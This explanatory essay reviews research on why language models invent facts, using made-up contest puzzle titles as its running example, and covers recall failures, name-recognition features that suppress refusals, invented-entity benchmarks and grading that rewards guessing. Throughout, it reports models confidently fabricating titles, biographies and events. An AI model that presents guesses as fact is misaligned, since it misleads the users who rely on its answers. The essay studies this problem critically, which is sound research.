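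Results for the same fact are unlikely to be fully independent, so this calculation overstates the problem. The separate figures for each direction give a better idea of its size. GPT-5 fails to recall about 35 per cent of the facts it encodes when judged on all four questions, and 17 per cent when judged on only the two direct ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the failure rate drops from about 26 per cent to 13 per cent. So roughly half of the gap comes from requiring the model to answer in reverse as well. That requirement is reasonable as a definition of knowledge, but many users ask only the direct question. With thinking switched on, GPT-5 fails the two direct questions for 5 per cent of the facts it encodes.

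The same asymmetry exaggerates the contrast between rare and popular facts. Suppose a model had a 95 per cent chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 85 per cent chance for a rare one. It would count as encoding 99.8 per cent of popular facts and 97.8 per cent of rare ones, a gap of 2 points, but as knowing 81 and 52 per cent, a gap of 29. A modest difference in difficulty would look like nearly equal storage and very unequal recall. The figures for GPT-5 don't prove that this happened, but they are hard to distinguish from the figures it would produce.

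Some of the evidence avoids this problem. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a pass mark of 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be correct, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. A lucky majority on one task therefore can't explain their high encoding rates. The effect of thinking is even better evidence, because a model faces the same four questions with and without it. GPT-5 could recall 22 per cent of the facts only with thinking, and it had no search engine.

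Thinking might have helped GPT-5 infer or guess some of those answers, since it came to know about one in six of the facts it did not encode. If it inferred or guessed the encoded facts at the same rate, that would account for about 6 of the 22 points. The other 16 are good evidence that the parameters held facts that plain questions did not bring out. Encoded facts may be easier to guess, though, so 16 could be somewhat high.

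The encoding tasks also give the model far more context than a user would. In one WikiProfile passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, the model has to name the bassist after reading the year, the city, the band's genre and the names of three other members. If the model produces a fact only with that much context, the fact is in its parameters, but a person who doesn't already have the passage has no practical way to retrieve it.

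### How thinking helps

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact even when the question has no steps to work through, such as where Oasis first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with thinking on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Thinking raised that count for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for one model on the harder set. Without thinking, many correct answers were so improbable that repeated attempts rarely produced them.

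Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the thinking contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on the harder questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the easier set. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come merely from switching the model into its thinking mode. On the harder set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never improved accuracy as much as real thinking did.

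The rest of the benefit comes mostly from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any that revealed the answer. They then gave the rest to the same model with thinking turned off, which recovered most of the improvement. For instance, a few true statements about Oasis in Manchester might make the club's name more probable, much as the Wikipedia passage does in WikiProfile.

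Thinking before answering can also introduce fabrications. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts stated during thinking, and found that answers were substantially more likely to be wrong when some of those facts were invented. A model that invents one puzzle title could then use it as a clue to the next.

Current models may not use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B, a model that already thinks before it answers, to "think step-by-step" raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two quizzes but did not improve its mathematics. Those gains are small, but the paper also found that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve access to stored facts. Training seems to matter in WikiProfile as well. Gemma 3 models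 have no special training in thinking. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the larger ones to reason first, those models became more likely to get a fact right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to get it right consistently.

Calderon and colleagues compare recall through thinking to the tip-of-the-tongue state in people, which Brown and McNeill described in 1966. A person in that state is sure they know a word but can't produce it, and often finds it by going over related ideas. Related facts help a model in a similar way. The comparison fits less well when recall fails, because a person typically reports being stuck, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a list of stock titles.

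### When the right answer loses by a margin

WikiProfile examines only a model's outputs. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the internals of eight open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as they answered 500 short factual questions. They later repeated the work on five more models with up to 14 billion parameters. They studied only the first token of each answer.

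As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each position, called the state, and a stack of layers updates that list one after another. After the last layer, the model combines the state with a fixed list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary to give the token a score. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. The margin is

margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival.

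If the correct token scores 14.0 and a wrong one scores 15.5, the margin is −1.5, which makes the wrong token about 4.5 times as probable (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). The model then gives the wrong answer even though the correct token scored almost as high.

Ruscio and Thompson applied the final scoring step to states from the middle layers to see whether the right answer had been present earlier. They called a failure readable if the correct token scored higher there than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. Between 23 and 42 per cent of the failures were readable, depending on the model. Two other ways of decoding the states gave 33 to 43 per cent and 27 to 31 per cent.

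Some of these will be due to chance, since a random pick among nine tokens is right 11 per cent of the time. A control decoder that Ruscio and Thompson trained on randomly chosen answers flagged 10 to 15 per cent. The properly trained decoder beat it by 14 to 21 points in every model, so the middle layers carried information about some answers that the models then got wrong. But all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures, and each found no readable answer in more than half. Many of the missing answers may not be stored in models of this size.

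Common words have an advantage over rare ones. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all 500 questions and scored the tokens against that average, which shows which tokens the model favours before the particular question has its effect. In 67 to 82 per cent of failures, the wrong token already scored higher than the right one, and tokens that are frequent in ordinary text tended to score higher (correlations of 0.50 to 0.57). But reducing the influence of frequency was rarely enough to correct a failure, and the right answer usually needed more support of its own. Removing the part of the state most closely linked to frequency corrected only 2 to 5 per cent of failures, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for a random change of the same size.

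Supplying that support worked much better. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the correct token's score to a level typical of the model's successful answers, that token ranked first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures. This is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge than it looks, because they had to know the answer to raise its score. The repair also worked no better on readable failures than on the rest, and in most comparisons it worked worse. The experiment shows that a low score at the last step is enough to lose a correct answer, but it doesn't establish whether the model had stored that answer.

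Ruscio and Thompson's evidence from different prompt formats bears more directly on the second view. They put the same question to a model in up to four layouts, such as "Question:" and "Answer:" or just "Q:" and "A:". Among 500 questions, they found 18 to 45 per model that the model answered correctly in one layout but started to answer wrongly in another. Copying the model's internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, corrected the first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases. A state copied from a different question did so in at most 12 per cent. For these questions, which were only 4 to 9 per cent of the total, the model plainly had the answer, and trivial formatting determined whether it gave it. Calderon and colleagues found no significant average difference between wordings, which is compatible with this result if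 a change of wording helps the model recall some facts but makes others harder to recall.

The current version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* corrects an error that had distorted the final scores in an earlier version, and withdraws a claim that models fall into two types. Ruscio and Thompson still describe some comparisons between groups of failures in the eight original models as provisional, but the five later models show the same general pattern.

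### From the first token to the whole title

The repair got the first token right in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, but the models completed the whole answer correctly in only 30 to 38 per cent. Ruscio and Thompson changed the model's state only once, at the start of the answer, and the model generated the rest without further changes. Sometimes the first token also fitted another possible answer, and the model may have completed that one instead.

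Titles are more vulnerable to this than birthplaces or years because they contain more tokens, and the model can get any of them wrong. If the first token is correct and the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each later token right, it would complete a six-token title correctly 59 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per token, it would do so 33 per cent of the time. Puns are especially difficult because the words that make a title memorable to a person are often improbable. In a list of hacking puzzles, for example, "Cyber" is a likely first word for a title, but "Tic-Tac-Toe" is unlikely to follow it.

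A model could therefore store part of a title, begin it correctly and invent the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's half-right "Komm süsser satisfiability" may be an example. The opening words are unusual enough to suggest recall, while "satisfiability" is a standard computer science term.

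## The third view: a familiar name is mistaken for knowledge of what it covers

The first two views explain why a model fails to give Hackergame's real puzzle titles, but not why it invents titles instead of saying "I don't know". On the third view, the model answers because it recognises the contest's name. Post-training has taught it to decline questions about unfamiliar things, but "Hackergame" is familiar, so it answers whether or not it can produce any real titles. This view is compatible with either of the first two because it explains only why the model answers, not what happened to the details.

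### Features inside a model

The evidence comes from the model's state, the list of numbers that its layers update. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, this list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns a dictionary of thousands of features, each a fixed list of numbers as long as the state, and rebuilds any given state from a few of them:

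state ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant list, each *d* is a feature, and each *a* is that feature's activation, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt state and the number of features in use. The second penalty keeps the sum short, or "sparse".

Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. They can also add more of the feature to the model's internal state while it runs and see how the answer changes, which they call steering.

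### Three names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, comes to answer or decline. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that has 30 million features and shows how features in one layer raise or lower the activity of others. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by steering the model.

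They first asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name. Without the chat format, Haiku had continued the text by making Batkin a pickleball player. As an assistant, it replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Features related to sport made it more likely to name one, but a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" had a stronger effect in favour of an apology. Those features received input from others that are active in any conversation with a user, which suggests that Haiku declines by default. "Unknown name" features added to the effect, and these too seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

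When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Steering experiments supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave uncertain responses such as "Hypothetical".

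The researchers then asked Haiku for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Haiku declined to answer. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened these "known answer" features enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too. Recognition of his name had apparently been enough to make Haiku try to name a paper.

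This evidence is detailed, but it covers very few prompts in a model that is now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how common they are. Steering also required activations well above those that occur naturally. Boosting the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, which is evidence against the account. The researchers accept that they have found only part of the mechanism.

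### From Karpathy to Hackergame

Nobody has published a similar trace for a question about Hackergame, so applying the mechanism to the contest is conjecture. It would work like this:

| Stage | A paper by Karpathy | Hackergame's puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| A question arrives in a chat | "Can't answer" features are active | The same features are active |
| The model processes the name | Karpathy's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features | The contest's name, which appears in every write-up, does the same |
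| The two groups compete | The "can't answer" features lose | The model starts a list |
| The model needs a detail | It produces no paper that Karpathy wrote | It produces no real title |
| Something else fills the gap | A famous paper from the same field | Stock items such as "classical cryptography" |

The Jordan question shows where the substitutes might come from. One route in the model led from Jordan to basketball, while another led from the word "sport" to sports in general. If the specific route is missing, the general one can still supply an answer. For a hacking contest, that answer would be puzzles typical of hacking contests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's list fits that description well.

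Publicity could make the problem worse. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that pages that name a contest but leave out its puzzles don't teach a model the puzzles' titles, but these pages would still make the contest's name more familiar. The model could then become more likely to list puzzles without becoming more accurate. Fabrication should then be most common for moderately famous names, since a model would decline to answer about obscure ones and could recall the details of very famous ones.

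The results from Li's twelve models fit this view only partly. GPT-4 responded that it didn't know, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the contest but invented its puzzles. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo got even the basics wrong and still answered. These models also differ in post-training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a familiar name.

### Players, films, cities and songs

In a larger study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for recognition features directly. They had Gemma 2 models complete sentences about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

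They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that separated the two groups. A feature's score for detecting known names was

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it,

and they reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find general features, they chose the one whose worst score across the four types was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

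Boosting the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, whatever type of name it concerned, including one about where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to give a precise date of birth for an invented player, Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

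The weaker result matters more here, because the third view requires familiarity to stop the model from declining to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write the "unknown" feature into the state, refusals fell sharply. The absence of an "unknown" signal therefore seems to matter more in this model than a strong "known" signal. The steering additions were also about twice the size of the state itself, so they show what the features can do more clearly than what they normally do.

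The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained version of Gemma, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training adapted an existing ability to recognise names to control refusals. The same features also affect recall. Boosting the "unknown" feature made later parts of the model draw less on the name, including parts that normally fetch facts about it. A model that barely recognises a name may therefore be more likely to decline to answer and less able to use what it has stored about it.

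However, the design leaves out the most relevant cases. Ferrando and colleagues discarded any name about which the model got exactly one fact right, which is roughly the case of a model that knows only when Hackergame began. Their "known" names are ones the model can say something true about. The study shows that recognition influences refusal, but it doesn't measure how often a model recognises a name and then invents facts about it.

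### Recognition and refusal in other models

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest replication in a newer model. It tested twelve models on 1,440 Polish names of people and cities, 240 of them invented. Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on each model's state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The classifier separated real names from invented ones in every family of models. In models trained extensively on Polish text, the classifier's score also rose with the number of people who viewed the name's Wikipedia page (correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, against 0.11 at most in the others). Familiarity in those models is a matter of degree, as the weak response to Karpathy's name suggested for Haiku.

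Only one of the twelve models, Gemma 4 12B, declined questions without special prompting. Steering it towards unfamiliarity raised refusals from 24 to 100 per cent for well-known names, and steering it towards familiarity cut them from 73 per cent to zero for unknown ones. This supports the third view more strongly than the original Gemma 2 result, because added familiarity removed the refusals completely. But Qwen3 14B, whose internal state also separated real from invented names, confidently made up answers to obscure questions.

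Brzezinka's earlier paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), shows the limit of such a signal. The signal could show that a model did not recognize the name "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether the model was about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. A useful warning would have to be about the particular answer rather than the name.

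Recognition can also have little effect on behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 real names and 50 invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia. A classifier separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on, yet the model fabricated answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented names. Llama 3.2 1B declined all the questions about invented names. On a second set of questions, Gemma declined 40 per cent of those about obviously invented names but only 13 per cent of those about plausible ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"

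Galeone and colleagues found that the direction in the model's state that separates real from invented names is almost at right angles to the one that produces refusals. The effect of adding the first direction to the state depended on how they had calculated it. A version based on the words that typically open cautious and confident answers cut fabrications about invented names from about 70 to about 40 per cent, while a version based on the model's own states increased fabrication. They also boosted a sparse-autoencoder feature for unrecognised names, with no effect on refusals. That seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who used the same model. This may be because the ineffective feature was in layer 22 of 26, which left few later layers for it to affect, while the best features in the earlier study were in the middle of the model. The samples were small, but they are enough to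 show that a model can represent the difference between real and invented names without acting on it.

A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, partially replicates the Batkin experiment in the pretrained model. Adding 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin made basketball the top answer for Batkin, though its probability rose only from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent. Those features probably include some that represent basketball itself, so the test may have transferred Jordan's sport along with the familiarity of his name. Removing them from the Jordan question did no more damage than removing the same number of random features, which does not support the idea of a small, separate recognition circuit. The pretrained model also had no tendency to decline to answer, as one would expect if post-training creates that default.

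Evidence from ten chat models is harder to reconcile with the view that models decline by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the gap in score between each model's top token for starting an answer and its top token for starting an abstention. They worked out how much each part of the model contributed to that gap. Support for answering built up over the first 80 per cent of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain. Support for abstaining came mostly from later layers and was often too weak to outweigh the support for answering. On average, the models favoured answering 27 per cent of the questions that had no answer.

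In these ten models, declining looks more like a late correction than a starting point. Both accounts could still be right, because Claude 3.5 Haiku may differ from these models, or its "can't answer" features could be active by default but affect the final scores only in late layers. The questions also differed. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or whose supplied text lacked the necessary information, and did not study false answers to answerable questions. A request for Hackergame's titles has a correct answer, so their results apply to it only indirectly.

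*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that when a panel of models was asked about people, some often answered "unknown", while others never declined and always produced a confident biography. The models that never declined show no sign of a default refusal that a familiar name could override.

### Names that nobody had used

If familiar names cause fabrication, models should not invent details about made-up names. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on names and technical terms built from pieces of real ones. They made names by combining a common pattern with a more specific phrase, so "Battle for" and "Wagner" became "Battle for Wagner". In technical terms, they replaced half the words, sometimes with blends of two real words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They then discarded anything that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion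 documents, which left 62,411 items, including thousands of imaginary conferences, competitions and festivals.

Six open-weight models answered questions about the whole set, and another model judged whether each response was an abstention. A response that treated the item as real counted as a fabrication. On average, the six fabricated 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether the item existed, and 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. Across all the questions, the rate ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The next table gives the rates for some models on a smaller set of invented names.

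| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low thinking | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster a second name. Larger models did not always fabricate less. Llama 3.3 70B fabricated a location for 36 per cent of the invented names, against 4 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But the smaller model's lower rate partly reflects a general tendency to abstain, since it also abstained relatively often on common, real things.

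Jung and Gonen also compared invented items with rare real ones, which appeared no more than 15 times in the document collection. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item. The rates for invented items were strongly correlated with those for rare items (0.78), but less so with those for common items (0.31). The models also tended to abstain from invented and rare items in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different name. Invented names are therefore a useful substitute for rare ones when testing abstention. They are less useful for testing accuracy, because a model that answers a question about a rare real thing may be right.

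These results could still fit the third view, because the names are new but their parts are familiar. "Delta", "train" and "crash" are all common in training text, and a model might mistake the combination for a known event. Gemma readily accepted the Treaty of Valmora, which also suggests this explanation. But familiar parts don't always have this effect, since "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" both activated Gemma 2 2B's "unknown" feature.

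A bigger problem is that familiarity alone can't explain the results in the table. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted only 5 per cent of the names when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for 80 per cent when asked where they were, even though the names were equally familiar in both cases. Asking where something happened implies that it did happen, and most of the models tended to accept the implication. Li's question about Hackergame also implied that the puzzles existed. They did exist, so even a model that was good at spotting false assumptions would have found none in the question.

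The third view therefore best explains fabrication in models that usually decline questions about unfamiliar names, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 4 12B. In those models, recognising a name can stop a refusal that would have prevented a fabrication. A model that seldom declines can fabricate details without mistaking a familiar name for knowledge. How often a model declines depends largely on what its developers rewarded in training.

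## The fourth view: models are trained and graded to guess

The fourth view is that a model invents puzzle titles because its training and tests give some chance of credit for a guess and none for "I don't know". Like the third view, it explains why a model answers but not what happened to the details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining leads models to produce false details even when the training text has no errors, and that later grading discourages them from saying "I don't know" instead. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI.

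"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example that closely resembles the Hackergame case. The researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real dissertation | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
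| DeepSeek R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |

GPT-4o's answer had the right university and a year that was off by one, but the title was made up. All three made-up titles would suit a researcher in Kalai's field.

### From judging statements to generating them

The argument about pretraining compares generating true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. In the judging test, half the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are *E* possible errors, the rule is to label a statement true when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

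error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their true share of the text.

The factor of two arises because each error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, while the model mislabels an error as true only if it gives that error a probability above 1/*E*. The model therefore generates any error it mislabels more than twice as often as the test includes it. The model can also mislabel a true statement as false by giving it too little probability. If δ is small, most of the missing probability has gone to false statements.

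Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate on the test is 0.5. With δ at zero, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks dates at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

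A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be bad at predicting text, so pretraining doesn't produce one. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave too much probability to everything above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training penalty. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain.

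### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues apply this result to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. They conclude that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, should have an error rate on these facts at least about equal to the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

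The reasoning uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many similar facts the text leaves out. A model can't know the missing facts, but a calibrated base model will still state answers about as often as the text does.

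The errors in this calculation therefore concern facts that the training text omits. A model with perfect memory would correctly recall the facts it had seen once, but the bound would still apply to it. If 20 per cent of the mentions of puzzle titles are of titles that appear only once, the bound implies that a base model should invent about a fifth of the titles it gives when answering similar questions. The bound doesn't predict whether the model will remember a title that appeared on a single page. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on rare facts suggest that it usually won't, which would make the real error rate higher.

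With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the exact bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of training statements, and *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For a billion statements about birthdays, with *s* at 20 per cent and δ at zero, the bound is 18.9 per cent. For 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 90 percentage points and the theorem guarantees nothing. Hackergame has had only a few hundred puzzles, so the bound is of little use for this contest alone. It could apply to the puzzle titles of all such contests together.

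The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements, although it may contain abstentions.
- Each answer is random and independent of the others.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training statements.

Kalai and colleagues expect false training text, alternative wordings and unfamiliar questions to raise the error rate. Puzzle titles also depart from the assumptions in ways that could lower the rate. A model can infer "Travel Photo 3.0" from "Travel Photo 2.0", and a request for any puzzles from 2023 has dozens of correct answers. The 20 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide for titles.

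References to books and articles are a harder case for the theory. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that publications usually appear in many places, such as CVs, personal websites and other articles, so few should be mentioned only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. They explain this by suggesting that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but then the bound does not account for an invented law review article, which has to be explained by poor storage or poor recall, as on the first two views.

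The bound also doesn't make fabrication inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never fabricate. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else. A language model can also avoid fabricating by abstaining, but something after pretraining has to teach it when to do so.

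### How grading discourages abstention

Post-training can teach a model to abstain or to guess, depending on how the developer scores its answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 2 per cent chance of being right scores a point once in fifty attempts on average, while "I don't know" never does. Training that raises the probability of high-scoring answers will then favour the guess. If wrong answers lose points, it can favour abstention instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to decline by default presumably came from post-training that rewarded caution.

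Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential public benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful response with factual errors. They argue that developers choose training data, methods and models partly by these scores, so benchmarks that reward guessing lead to models that guess.

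Results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that ranking models by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable one. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined 63.2 per cent. Such a ranking puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

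### When a guess is worth making

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a wrong answer costs. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model whose confidence is accurate gains by answering only when that confidence exceeds the threshold. The table applies the rule to a model that has a 70 per cent chance of giving Hackergame's founding year correctly and a 2 per cent chance of giving a real puzzle title.

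| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for the year | Expected score for the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.70 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.96 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | −2.92 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −8.80 |

When *t* is 0.5, the best response gives the year and declines to name a puzzle, whereas under plain accuracy it gives both, and a longer list of puzzles is better still. If the grader scores each title separately, five guesses that each have a 2 per cent chance of being right gain an average of 0.1 points in total under plain accuracy, but lose an average of 4.8 when *t* is 0.5.

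Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard seems worth using. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program kept the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table gives accuracy under ordinary instructions, and the score when the instructions set *t* at 0.5 by offering half a point for abstaining. The scores in the table instead deduct 1 point for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive.

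| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.5 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer interested only in accuracy would leave it out. When the scoring penalized wrong answers, the check raised every model's score. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look harmful. But the researchers did not train any models under the two rules, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fabrication the benchmarks have caused.

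### How current models differ

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalises guessing. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* at 0.5. The company scales the result to run from −100 to 100. At launch, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

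The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers are false.

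Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Gemini models at high effort.

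The published scores are enough to estimate what four of the models did with every 100 questions. The estimates may be off by a point or so because the scores are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
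| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

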